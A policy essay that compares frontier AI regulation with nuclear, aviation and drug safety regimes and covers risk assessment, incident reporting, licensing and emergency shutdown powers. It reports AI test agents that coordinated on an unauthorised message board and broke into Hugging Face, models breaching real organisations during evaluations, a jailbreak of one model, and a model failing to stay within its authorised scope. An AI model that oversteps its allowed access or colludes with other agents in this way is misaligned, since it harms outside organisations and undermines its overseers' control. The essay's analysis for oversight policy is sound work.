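Utilities that hoped to sell electricity to cities could not buy 17 miles of land around each plant either, so engineers replaced distance with a barrier. General Electric built an early one, a steel sphere 225 feet across, around the Navy's prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York. Containment buildings then became normal for American power reactors. The AEC told designers to make them strong enough for the "maximum credible accident", the worst event that engineers found believable. A burst pipe or a loss of grid power counted, but a meteor strike did not. *Emergency Planning Considerations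 for Advanced Nuclear Power Reactors* (Farnum, Jones and colleagues, 2020) summarises the AEC's 1962 siting rule, which limited the dose to a person who stood at the edge of the site for two hours after such an accident to 25 rem, too low to cause radiation sickness. A plant with a tighter building could therefore use a smaller site.

OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it isolated Astra's test environments before it knew how dangerous the model was. Isolation during testing costs a developer much less than empty land cost a utility. Once the model goes on sale, it can no longer be isolated from customers, so the developer depends on safeguards whose strength nobody has measured.

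### When the experts say they don't know

Without a record of accidents, the AEC had to rely on judgement, and it also had a duty to promote nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes a case from 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, a much less familiar design than the usual water-cooled type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that there was "insufficient information" to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. A member of the majority argued that waiting might delay "a very important program". When the governor of Michigan asked for the advisers' report, the AEC refused.

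Ten years later, in October 1966, loose metal plates blocked the flow of coolant in that reactor, and some of its fuel melted. Nobody was hurt and little radiation escaped. The AEC could say that its safeguards had worked, but the accident also gave its advisers grounds to say they had been right to hesitate.

Congress had reacted long before the accident, in 1957, by making the advisers a permanent statutory body and requiring the AEC to publish their reports on licence applications. That reform needed no accident data, and an AI regulator could copy it. The public could then at least find out when outside experts tell a developer that they cannot vouch for a model.

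### Putting a number on a meltdown

In 1957 the AEC's Brookhaven laboratory published WASH-740, the first substantial study of what a major accident at a civilian reactor could do. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the NRC's historian, recounts its history. The study estimated that the worst case, a sudden loss of cooling water combined with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment, would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Experts polled by the AEC put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

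A 1965 update estimated more deaths in the worst case, perhaps 45,000, because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a firm to estimate the probability of a major accident. The firm had little operating data and could conclude only that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With the 1,000 reactors that planners had in mind, that could mean up to two a year. A second method put the probability between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion, so the two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not release the update until 1973, when the threat of a lawsuit forced it to.

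The AEC tried again in 1972 and hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead the Reactor Safety Study. His team used fault trees, which engineers had developed for missiles in the 1960s. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through every combination of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The team combined fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a first fault. The core damage calculation that nuclear engineers use today developed from this work, and the general method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

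The AEC expected the study to confirm a figure of one in a million, but the 1974 draft put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year. Most of the risk came from small leaks, operators' mistakes and single causes that disabled several safety systems at once, rather than from the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Much of the study's value came from identifying these neglected paths to a meltdown, which a team could do without knowing exactly how likely each one was.

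The summary in the final 1975 report presented the numbers with far more confidence than the data allowed, and critics attacked it. In 1977 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the report. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much. They added that nobody can prove that a fault tree is complete. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

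Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, which the operators made worse. The study had singled out both small coolant losses and operator errors as contributors to risk. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes how the accident rescued the method. The accident also led to rules that nobody had managed to write beforehand. Farnum and colleagues note that before 1979 there were no specific requirements for emergency planning outside the plant. Afterwards the NRC required plans for everyone within about ten miles.

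The industry thought the 1975 estimate overstated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the utilities' own research institute, argued that the numbers were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. By the Fukushima accident in 2011, power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five had melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, about six times the rate in the draft. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American plants and did not cover the Soviet reactor or the Japanese tsunami. Still, a regulator who trusted the estimate would have been too relaxed, and would have done better to use the study to look for weak points.

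AI developers could already list the ways an agent might get out of a test environment, and the single faults that would disable several safeguards, without giving any of them a probability.

### Rules written before the crash, and after it

Aviation fits the critics' account better. Americans had been flying for more than two decades when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. By then, so many barnstormers and airmail pilots had died that manufacturers lobbied for federal rules, which they hoped would reassure customers.

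The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a well-known case of learning from a crash. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. British investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flying. The metal cracked after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. In De Havilland's own test in 1953, the year after the aircraft entered service, a fuselage section had survived about 18,000 cycles. But the company had earlier put that section under very high pressure to check its strength, which toughened the metal around the weak points, so the test overstated how long the aircraft in service would last. An AI evaluation can mislead in the same way if the model is tested in one configuration and released in another.

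The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also regulates designs that nobody has flown. If an aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions", which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. In 2007 it wrote them for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, more than two years before the aircraft's first flight. Among other things, the design had to prevent a cell from overheating uncontrollably.

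In January 2013 batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for about three months. Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent hot gas less than once in ten million flight hours. This happened twice in the fleet's first 52,000 hours. The FAA's special conditions for the batteries had covered the right hazard, but Boeing's calculation that it had met them was wrong by a factor of several hundred. Nobody died, partly because the fleet was still small when the error was discovered.

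Special conditions are probably the closest aviation precedent for a new AI model. They allow a regulator to act on a novel hazard before it hurts anyone. They would be hard to copy because they require the "same level of safety", which the FAA can judge against the rest of the aircraft, while an AI regulator has no comparable benchmark.

### What a clean record can prove

People often cite the absence of any AI catastrophe as reassurance. The statistical "rule of three" estimates how much reassurance a clean record provides. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest p they cannot rule out, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3.

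Three hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 100. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

Concorde shows how a good record can mislead. It flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, but made only about 80,000 flights in that time. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a rate as high as one fatal crash every 27,000 flights, when ordinary jets had about one every million. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed outside Paris and killed 113 people, and the model's fatal accident rate went from the best of any airliner to one of the worst.

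Testing becomes impractical for the rarest failures. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that, a maker would need three billion hours without such a failure, which 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to collect. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made similar calculations for flight-control software in 1993 and concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish such reliability. Nuclear planners had the same problem. When Lewis and his colleagues reported, American commercial reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years, too few to rule out meltdown rates much below one per 100 reactor-years. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that fault trees could ever give high confidence that the true rate was well below the limit set by experience.

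AI developers have one advantage, because they can copy a model and run 30,000 trials in a day or two. When OpenAI reports that Astra never attacked the systems around its task in tests that simulated the Hugging Face evaluation, readers need to know how many tests it ran. The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A tester can sample ordinary customers' requests, but nobody can draw a random sample of what a determined attacker will try next year, or of situations that the model confidently classifies as real use.

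The other assumption is that trials are independent, and AI agents can break it in a way that chlorine valves cannot. If 1,000 agents work separately and none misbehaves, that counts as 1,000 trials, but if they can exchange messages, one agent's bad idea can reach all the others, and the 1,000 trials may provide little more evidence than one.

### Downer's explanation of safe airliners

Airliners come close to one failure in a billion hours, although nobody can test them to that standard. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer doubts that the tests and calculations used in certification can explain this. Every test involves judgements about whether it resembles real flight, and some of those judgements will be wrong, as one was for the Comet's test section. Some accidents are therefore unavoidable, even when engineers do everything that anyone could reasonably ask of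 them.

Downer argues that airliners became reliable because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and airlines flew them an enormous amount. Each crash exposed a mistaken assumption, which engineers corrected, and the correction stayed useful because the next aircraft was much like the last. Aircraft whose makers innovate boldly have worse records. He thinks nuclear reactors meet neither condition, since there are only a few hundred, of many designs, and society could not tolerate learning from many meltdowns.

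New types of airliner are the main difficulty for Downer's argument. The 787's carbon-fibre body and electrical system differed considerably from those of older aircraft, yet it flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, in 2025. Analysis and testing must have contributed something to that record. Downer can answer that Boeing brought a great deal of knowledge over from its earlier jets, and that the batteries, which did fail, were the part with the least history. The Boeing 737 MAX also supports his argument. It was a modest update of a very familiar aircraft, and its two crashes, which killed 346 people, involved a flight-control function that was new to the 737.

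For common faults, AI meets one of Downer's conditions. People send the leading chatbots billions of messages a day, so a fault that occurs once in a million messages will appear thousands of times daily. Developers can therefore learn about such faults faster than any aircraft maker. But they replace their models within months, and the lessons carry over only as far as the new model resembles the old one. Nobody knows how close the resemblance is, since a change in training can alter behaviour that the developer meant to leave alone. For rare disasters, AI meets neither condition. Changing models more slowly would help, though a developer would have to keep a design stable for much longer than any has so far.

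### The AI record in late 2026

AI now has a record of accidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

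Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of that month. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models got into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such events to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

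None of these incidents killed anyone, so they fall far short of a catastrophe as the state laws define it. Nuclear engineers would call them precursors. In 1979 the NRC began a programme that calculates, for mishaps at power plants, how likely each was to end in core damage, given what had already gone wrong. This gives the NRC evidence about meltdowns from plants that have never had one. An AI agency could analyse the Hugging Face attack in the same way, for example by asking what the agents could have done if their target had been a hospital network.

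The record is also lopsided, consisting mostly of cases in which AI agents hacked something or escaped from a test, with almost no public evidence on biological weapons. A regulator could write a fairly specific rule about test environments today, but would have to regulate biological risk with little evidence, much as Teller's committee regulated reactors.

Two schools of thought about accidents disagree over what the Hugging Face attack means for safety plans. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters whatever their managers do, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may add further interactions. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic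 control and a nuclear plant, and found that some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few failures. Staff at these organisations train constantly, report mistakes, check one another's work and let whoever knows most decide in an emergency. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the good safety record suggested, which he took as support for Perrow.

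Perrow's theory fits how the attack began, since agents that were meant to be alone formed a group. It fits the rest less well, because the attack lasted three days, ample time for a person to stop it, and no one at OpenAI noticed. The Berkeley researchers think good organisations can prevent that kind of failure, but their examples depend on familiarity. Aircraft carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment they know well, and staff who supervise a new model every few months can't build up that experience.

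### Reporting what went wrong

A record of accidents and near misses helps other companies only if they hear about it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

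The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and sends out warnings. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. Accident investigations also aim to find out what happened and prevent a repetition, not to assign blame, as the head of the Flight Safety Foundation explains in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. He thinks AI would benefit from this "learning culture", but warns against waiting for a catastrophe, as aviation did.

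AI developers now have reporting duties of their own, which differ in speed and in what sets them off:

| Rule | What a firm must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
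| US aviation | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and took place during a hacking evaluation, so a company's lawyers could argue that California had no right to a report. The statute would then exclude the kind of near miss that the NRC and NASA collect reports on. Airlines have to report certain serious incidents even when nobody is hurt.

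The reporting deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents, and a company with worse monitoring would have longer to report because it would discover the incident later. A state could address this by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do, as aviation rules require flight recorders.

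Copying aviation's protection from blame would be harder. A pilot's report stays anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. With only a handful of frontier developers, most readers could guess which company an anonymous report came from, so the law would have to provide the protection. At present, companies have a legal reason to report less. California's attorney general based his lawsuit against OpenAI partly on a count of incidents, and a company that expects each report to be used as evidence against it will interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as it can.

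Exempting companies from liability entirely would be a mistake, since the prospect of paying damages is one of the few things that makes careless developers take more care. American aviation law offers a compromise. Courts cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still sue and prove the facts themselves. The board cannot punish anyone, and it takes charge of the wreckage and recorders whether or not the airline agrees. None of the three state AI laws creates such an investigator. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own findings, but they could do so because OpenAI chose to let them see the evidence.

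## Permission to operate

A nuclear regulator can investigate without the company's consent because a power company that keeps inspectors out can lose its operating licence. No AI developer needs a licence. This is an important difference, and critics of the industrial comparison often treat it as decisive, but several of the older industrial regimes do not approve safety plans either.

### Who approves what

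| Regime | Permission a firm needs before it starts | Does an official approve the safety plan? |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Licences from the NRC to build and to operate | Yes, as part of the application |
| UK offshore installations | The regulator's acceptance of the safety case | Yes |
| US airlines | A certificate from the FAA, which also approves each type of aircraft | Yes, the FAA must find the safety management system acceptable |
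| EU Seveso sites with the largest tonnages | No licence under the directive, though other laws usually require permits | Not formally; the authority examines the safety report and must ban operation if precautions are seriously deficient |
| US offshore drilling | A federal permit for each well | No, outside auditors check the safety management programme |
| US meat plants | A grant of inspection from the Department of Agriculture | No, but the plant has up to 90 days to show that its hazard plan works |
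| US process safety management | None | No, the firm reviews its own readiness |
| Frontier AI under the three state laws | None | No |

Officials can control an activity without approving the firm's plan for it, as they do with meat plants and drilling rigs. Federal inspectors examine every carcass in a slaughterhouse, and the plant cannot sell meat without their mark. For offshore drilling, the regulator reviews the design of each well. Of the seven industrial regimes, only the bleach factory's, like the state AI laws, requires neither a permit nor an approved plan. Even there, OSHA can hold the factory to accepted engineering codes, and AI has no such codes.

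Approval does not guarantee safety either. On 16 April 2010 the US offshore regulator approved BP's procedure for temporarily sealing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Four days later the well blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The crew had misread a pressure test, the most important step in the procedure, and no federal rule explained how to carry out or interpret that test.

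### What a licence adds

A licence requirement puts the burden of proof on the firm, so if the evidence is inconclusive, the firm can't go ahead as it otherwise could. This matters more for AI than for most industries because the evidence about a new model is often inconclusive.

American drug law shows how much the default matters. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept requesting more, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still requesting data in late 1961, when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that a new drug stays off the market until the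 FDA approves it.

OpenAI proposed a weaker rule for AI than the one Kelsey worked under, which at least let her reject an application as incomplete. Under the company's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, the government would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), who reviews the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the strength of such a check depends on the agency's staffing.

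A licensed firm can also lose its permission to operate. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC did not have to show that an accident was about to happen. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

The power to close a plant still depends on a lawful standard. In 1999 the Department of Agriculture tried to close Supreme Beef, a Dallas meat processor, by withdrawing its inspectors after the company's ground beef failed three rounds of salmonella tests. The courts stopped the department because the law allowed it to act against insanitary conditions in the plant, and the salmonella could have arrived with the meat. An AI regulator that could revoke licences but had no legal definition of an unsafe model would probably lose similar cases.

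Licensing also gives firms a reason to share information. An applicant that leaves a question unanswered delays its own approval, and after approval it must keep reporting and let inspectors in. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, a developer gains nothing by disclosing more than the minimum. Applicants for a license can still lie. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control function involved in both 737 MAX crashes.

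A legislature can create each of these effects without requiring a full licence. It could require a developer to prove its case before release, let an agency halt a model, or give inspectors a right of access. Existing AI law does a little of this.

### What governments can already do

New York requires large frontier developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027. The state can take action against a company that fails to register, although The Paypers reports that a spokesperson would not explain how it would do so. Officials can use registration to see which companies to watch, but a company can register without satisfying anyone about safety.

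The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A developer can still release a model before the Commission reviews it, so the Commission has to notice a problem and build a case while people are using the model.

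There is no such federal statute. Developers can volunteer their models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Even so, the federal government stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes the case.

On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards, and had told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe.

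Sexton suspects that the government's response to Fable 5 was political. He argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but drew a very different response, and notes that Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had broken down. But the comparison he cites for the two models is about coding, so it does not show that a jailbroken GPT-5.5 would have been equally dangerous. His complaint about procedure is stronger, because the government published no test that Fable 5 had failed, so other developers could not learn what to avoid.

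The directive also shows that the government can find a way to stop American developers from releasing a model, even though they don't need permission. Companies therefore face some of the uncertainty of a licensing system, without the public getting the routine checks that come with one.

### Powers to stop a model

Most of the federal proposals would let the government intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has the most detailed procedure, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

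1. The largest developers hire a licensed independent verification organisation. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
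3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order can cover development and internal use as well as release, and it must state the conditions for lifting it. An order normally also covers models that the developer makes by modifying the named model.

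The bill has a gap in how it handles problems short of an emergency. A verifier may conclude that a model's safeguards are no longer acceptable, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits no longer outweighing its catastrophic risk. The verifier then has seven days to report, and the developer has seven more to say what it will do. This procedure does not take the model out of use in the meantime. Sexton similarly criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

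Because the Secretary bears the burden of proof, weak measurement favours the developer. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that the bill is meant to address, but it fell far short of a catastrophe, which the bill defines much as the state laws do. To restrict the model afterwards, the Secretary would have had to show that a much worse attack was impending. A nuclear regulator that found similar lapses in a plant's controls could keep the plant shut until the owner fixed them.

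Anthropic's proposals have varied more. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that in June 2026 the company called for FAA-style inspections before release, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. The draft bill it later gave to members of Congress was much narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic had good reason to want that after the unexplained order in June, but the draft goes well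 beyond preventing another one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by the company's chief executive on 30 November, again supports giving government the power to block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay. But he wrote on social media that the October draft "did not try to do any of the very nice sensible things" in the essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities, so the next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists support will show whether the company's policy follows the essay or the October draft.

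California's November 2026 recommendations include state standards and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act's bar on new state obligations does not obviously cover the shutdown power, so that power might stand even if the Act blocked the state's verification scheme.

### Permission first, or prohibition

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes closest to nuclear licensing. She released it on 1 October as a framework, not an introduced bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Every charter would need approval again after ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities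 and get federal approval before release. Inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

The proposal would give the government all three advantages of a licence, but it would also require Congress to judge each large company, whereas Congress does not vote on whether a particular reactor may start up. The framework also leaves "AI company" undefined, so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own models would need a charter.

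The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the most dangerous systems and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria in the bill's definition of superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Current models already do the first two to some extent, so the reach of the ban depends on whether a system has to meet one criterion or all of them. The pause would also reverse the burden of proof more completely than any licence, because no developer could apply for an exception.

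### After the November election

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, with majorities of 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Neither majority is near the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has dismissed calls for AI regulation.

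Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act since the election, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its own successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan has published an outline but no bill text.

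The AI Kill Switch Act, covered in the same article, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or shut down. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, has since become the fourth-ranking House Democrat and wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill but had published no text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the Senate bill would let the government block certain releases and let companies challenge the decision in court.

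By early December, the election had changed who writes the bills and made a stronger version of FRONTIER more likely to reach a vote, but no new power to stop a model had become law.

### The missing start-up day

Regulators can require permission for a nuclear plant at a clear moment, before operators load the fuel and start the chain reaction. Until then the reactor is fairly harmless, and inspectors can examine the finished plant while it is cold. The NRC has also let new reactors start in stages, allowing tests at up to 5 per cent of full power before permitting more.

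An AI model can do harm before it is finished. Developers train agents by letting them run code and use tools, and they test a model's hacking ability by having it attack computer systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, and at least one of the models was unreleased. Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the attack.

Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, but the bill might not have applied to the breach because it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act handles this better, since its emergency orders can apply to models in development. The state laws also cover internal deployment, but only through companies' own descriptions and summaries.

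Amodei would go further and require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. Nobody knows a model's abilities before it is trained, so an assessment at that stage could reveal little about them. It could still cover the test environment, the security of the weights, and the company's ability to stop a run, all of which an inspector can check. A second review, before staff start using the model widely, could examine what the model can do. American nuclear regulation has used two similar steps, a construction permit based on a preliminary design and an operating licence that required a final safety analysis.

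Internal use also makes recursive self-improvement possible. To slow it, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and that regulators be able to extend the wait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, quotes him comparing the wait to a reactor's control rod, which slows the chain reaction. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

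The arithmetic partly supports the comparison. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a model and needs each model's help to build the next. A 90-day wait for permission to use each model would lengthen the interval between models from 120 days to 210, a factor of 1.75. If automation later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the interval from 30 days to 120, a factor of four. The wait therefore slows development most when development is fastest. With a 14-day wait and a 30-day building time, the developer would produce a model every 44 days.

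The calculation assumes that the developer does nothing else while it waits, but older models would keep working on the next model, and the developer could overlap its projects. Each new model might also be a larger step than the last. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Inspectors would also have to decide which uses count. For example, asking the new model to fix a bug in the training code helps to build the next one, if only slightly.

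Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a more basic objection to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection is a serious problem for a licence that certifies a model as safe, but much less of one for permission that depends on containment or for a rule that keeps a model in the laboratory when the evidence is inconclusive.

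### Restraint without a rule

Developers have recently held models back without being ordered to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters. A licensing regulator would probably have wanted the same result, and OpenAI reached it without months of paperwork. But OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as reliable, and it can reverse the decision whenever it is satisfied.

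The White House tried to make this kind of restraint more general. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois law will be stricter, because it makes the audit a legal duty.

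Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It has also held back internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that the company released two new frontier models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the month it announced the delay. These decisions are costly for a company that has just sold shares to the public. Still, an outsider can infer little from them about what Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to overtake it, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that even Amodei thinks the industry should not regulate itself.

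Voluntary restraint also does nothing about a company that declines to take part, so a government needs the power to stop that company. The Fable 5 directive is the best argument for writing that power into law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to describe the danger, give reasons, say what would end the order, and defend it at a hearing. The act would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials who wanted to avoid the hearing could issue another export directive and cite national security instead.

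The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three of them from one party, to make it hard for a president to decide which reactors run. Trump still dismissed one commissioner in June 2025, before his term ended. A new AI commission might be no better protected. If so, a developer's main defence against a political order would be a published standard and written reasons that a judge can check.

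## Model releases and the review cycle of a plan

A chemical plant usually changes little in a year, so the older industrial regimes require a full review of its safety plan only every few years. Frontier developers replace their models so often that a plan, or an official's approval of one, could be out of date within weeks.

### Review intervals and release dates

| Plan | Routine review | What prompts an earlier one |
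|---|---|---|
| EU Seveso safety report | At least every 5 years | A major accident, new safety knowledge or a significant modification |
| US process hazard analysis | At least every 5 years | Nothing, but the firm assesses each change separately |
| UK offshore safety case | At least every 5 years | An order from the regulator |
| Nuclear plant, under international guidance | Typically every 10 years | A licence renewal, or a restart after a long shutdown |
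| US food plans | Yearly for meat, seafood and juice; every 3 years for most other food | A change that could affect the hazards |
| California SB 53 framework | At least yearly | Criteria that the developer writes into its framework |
| New York RAISE Act framework (from 2027) | At least yearly | As California |
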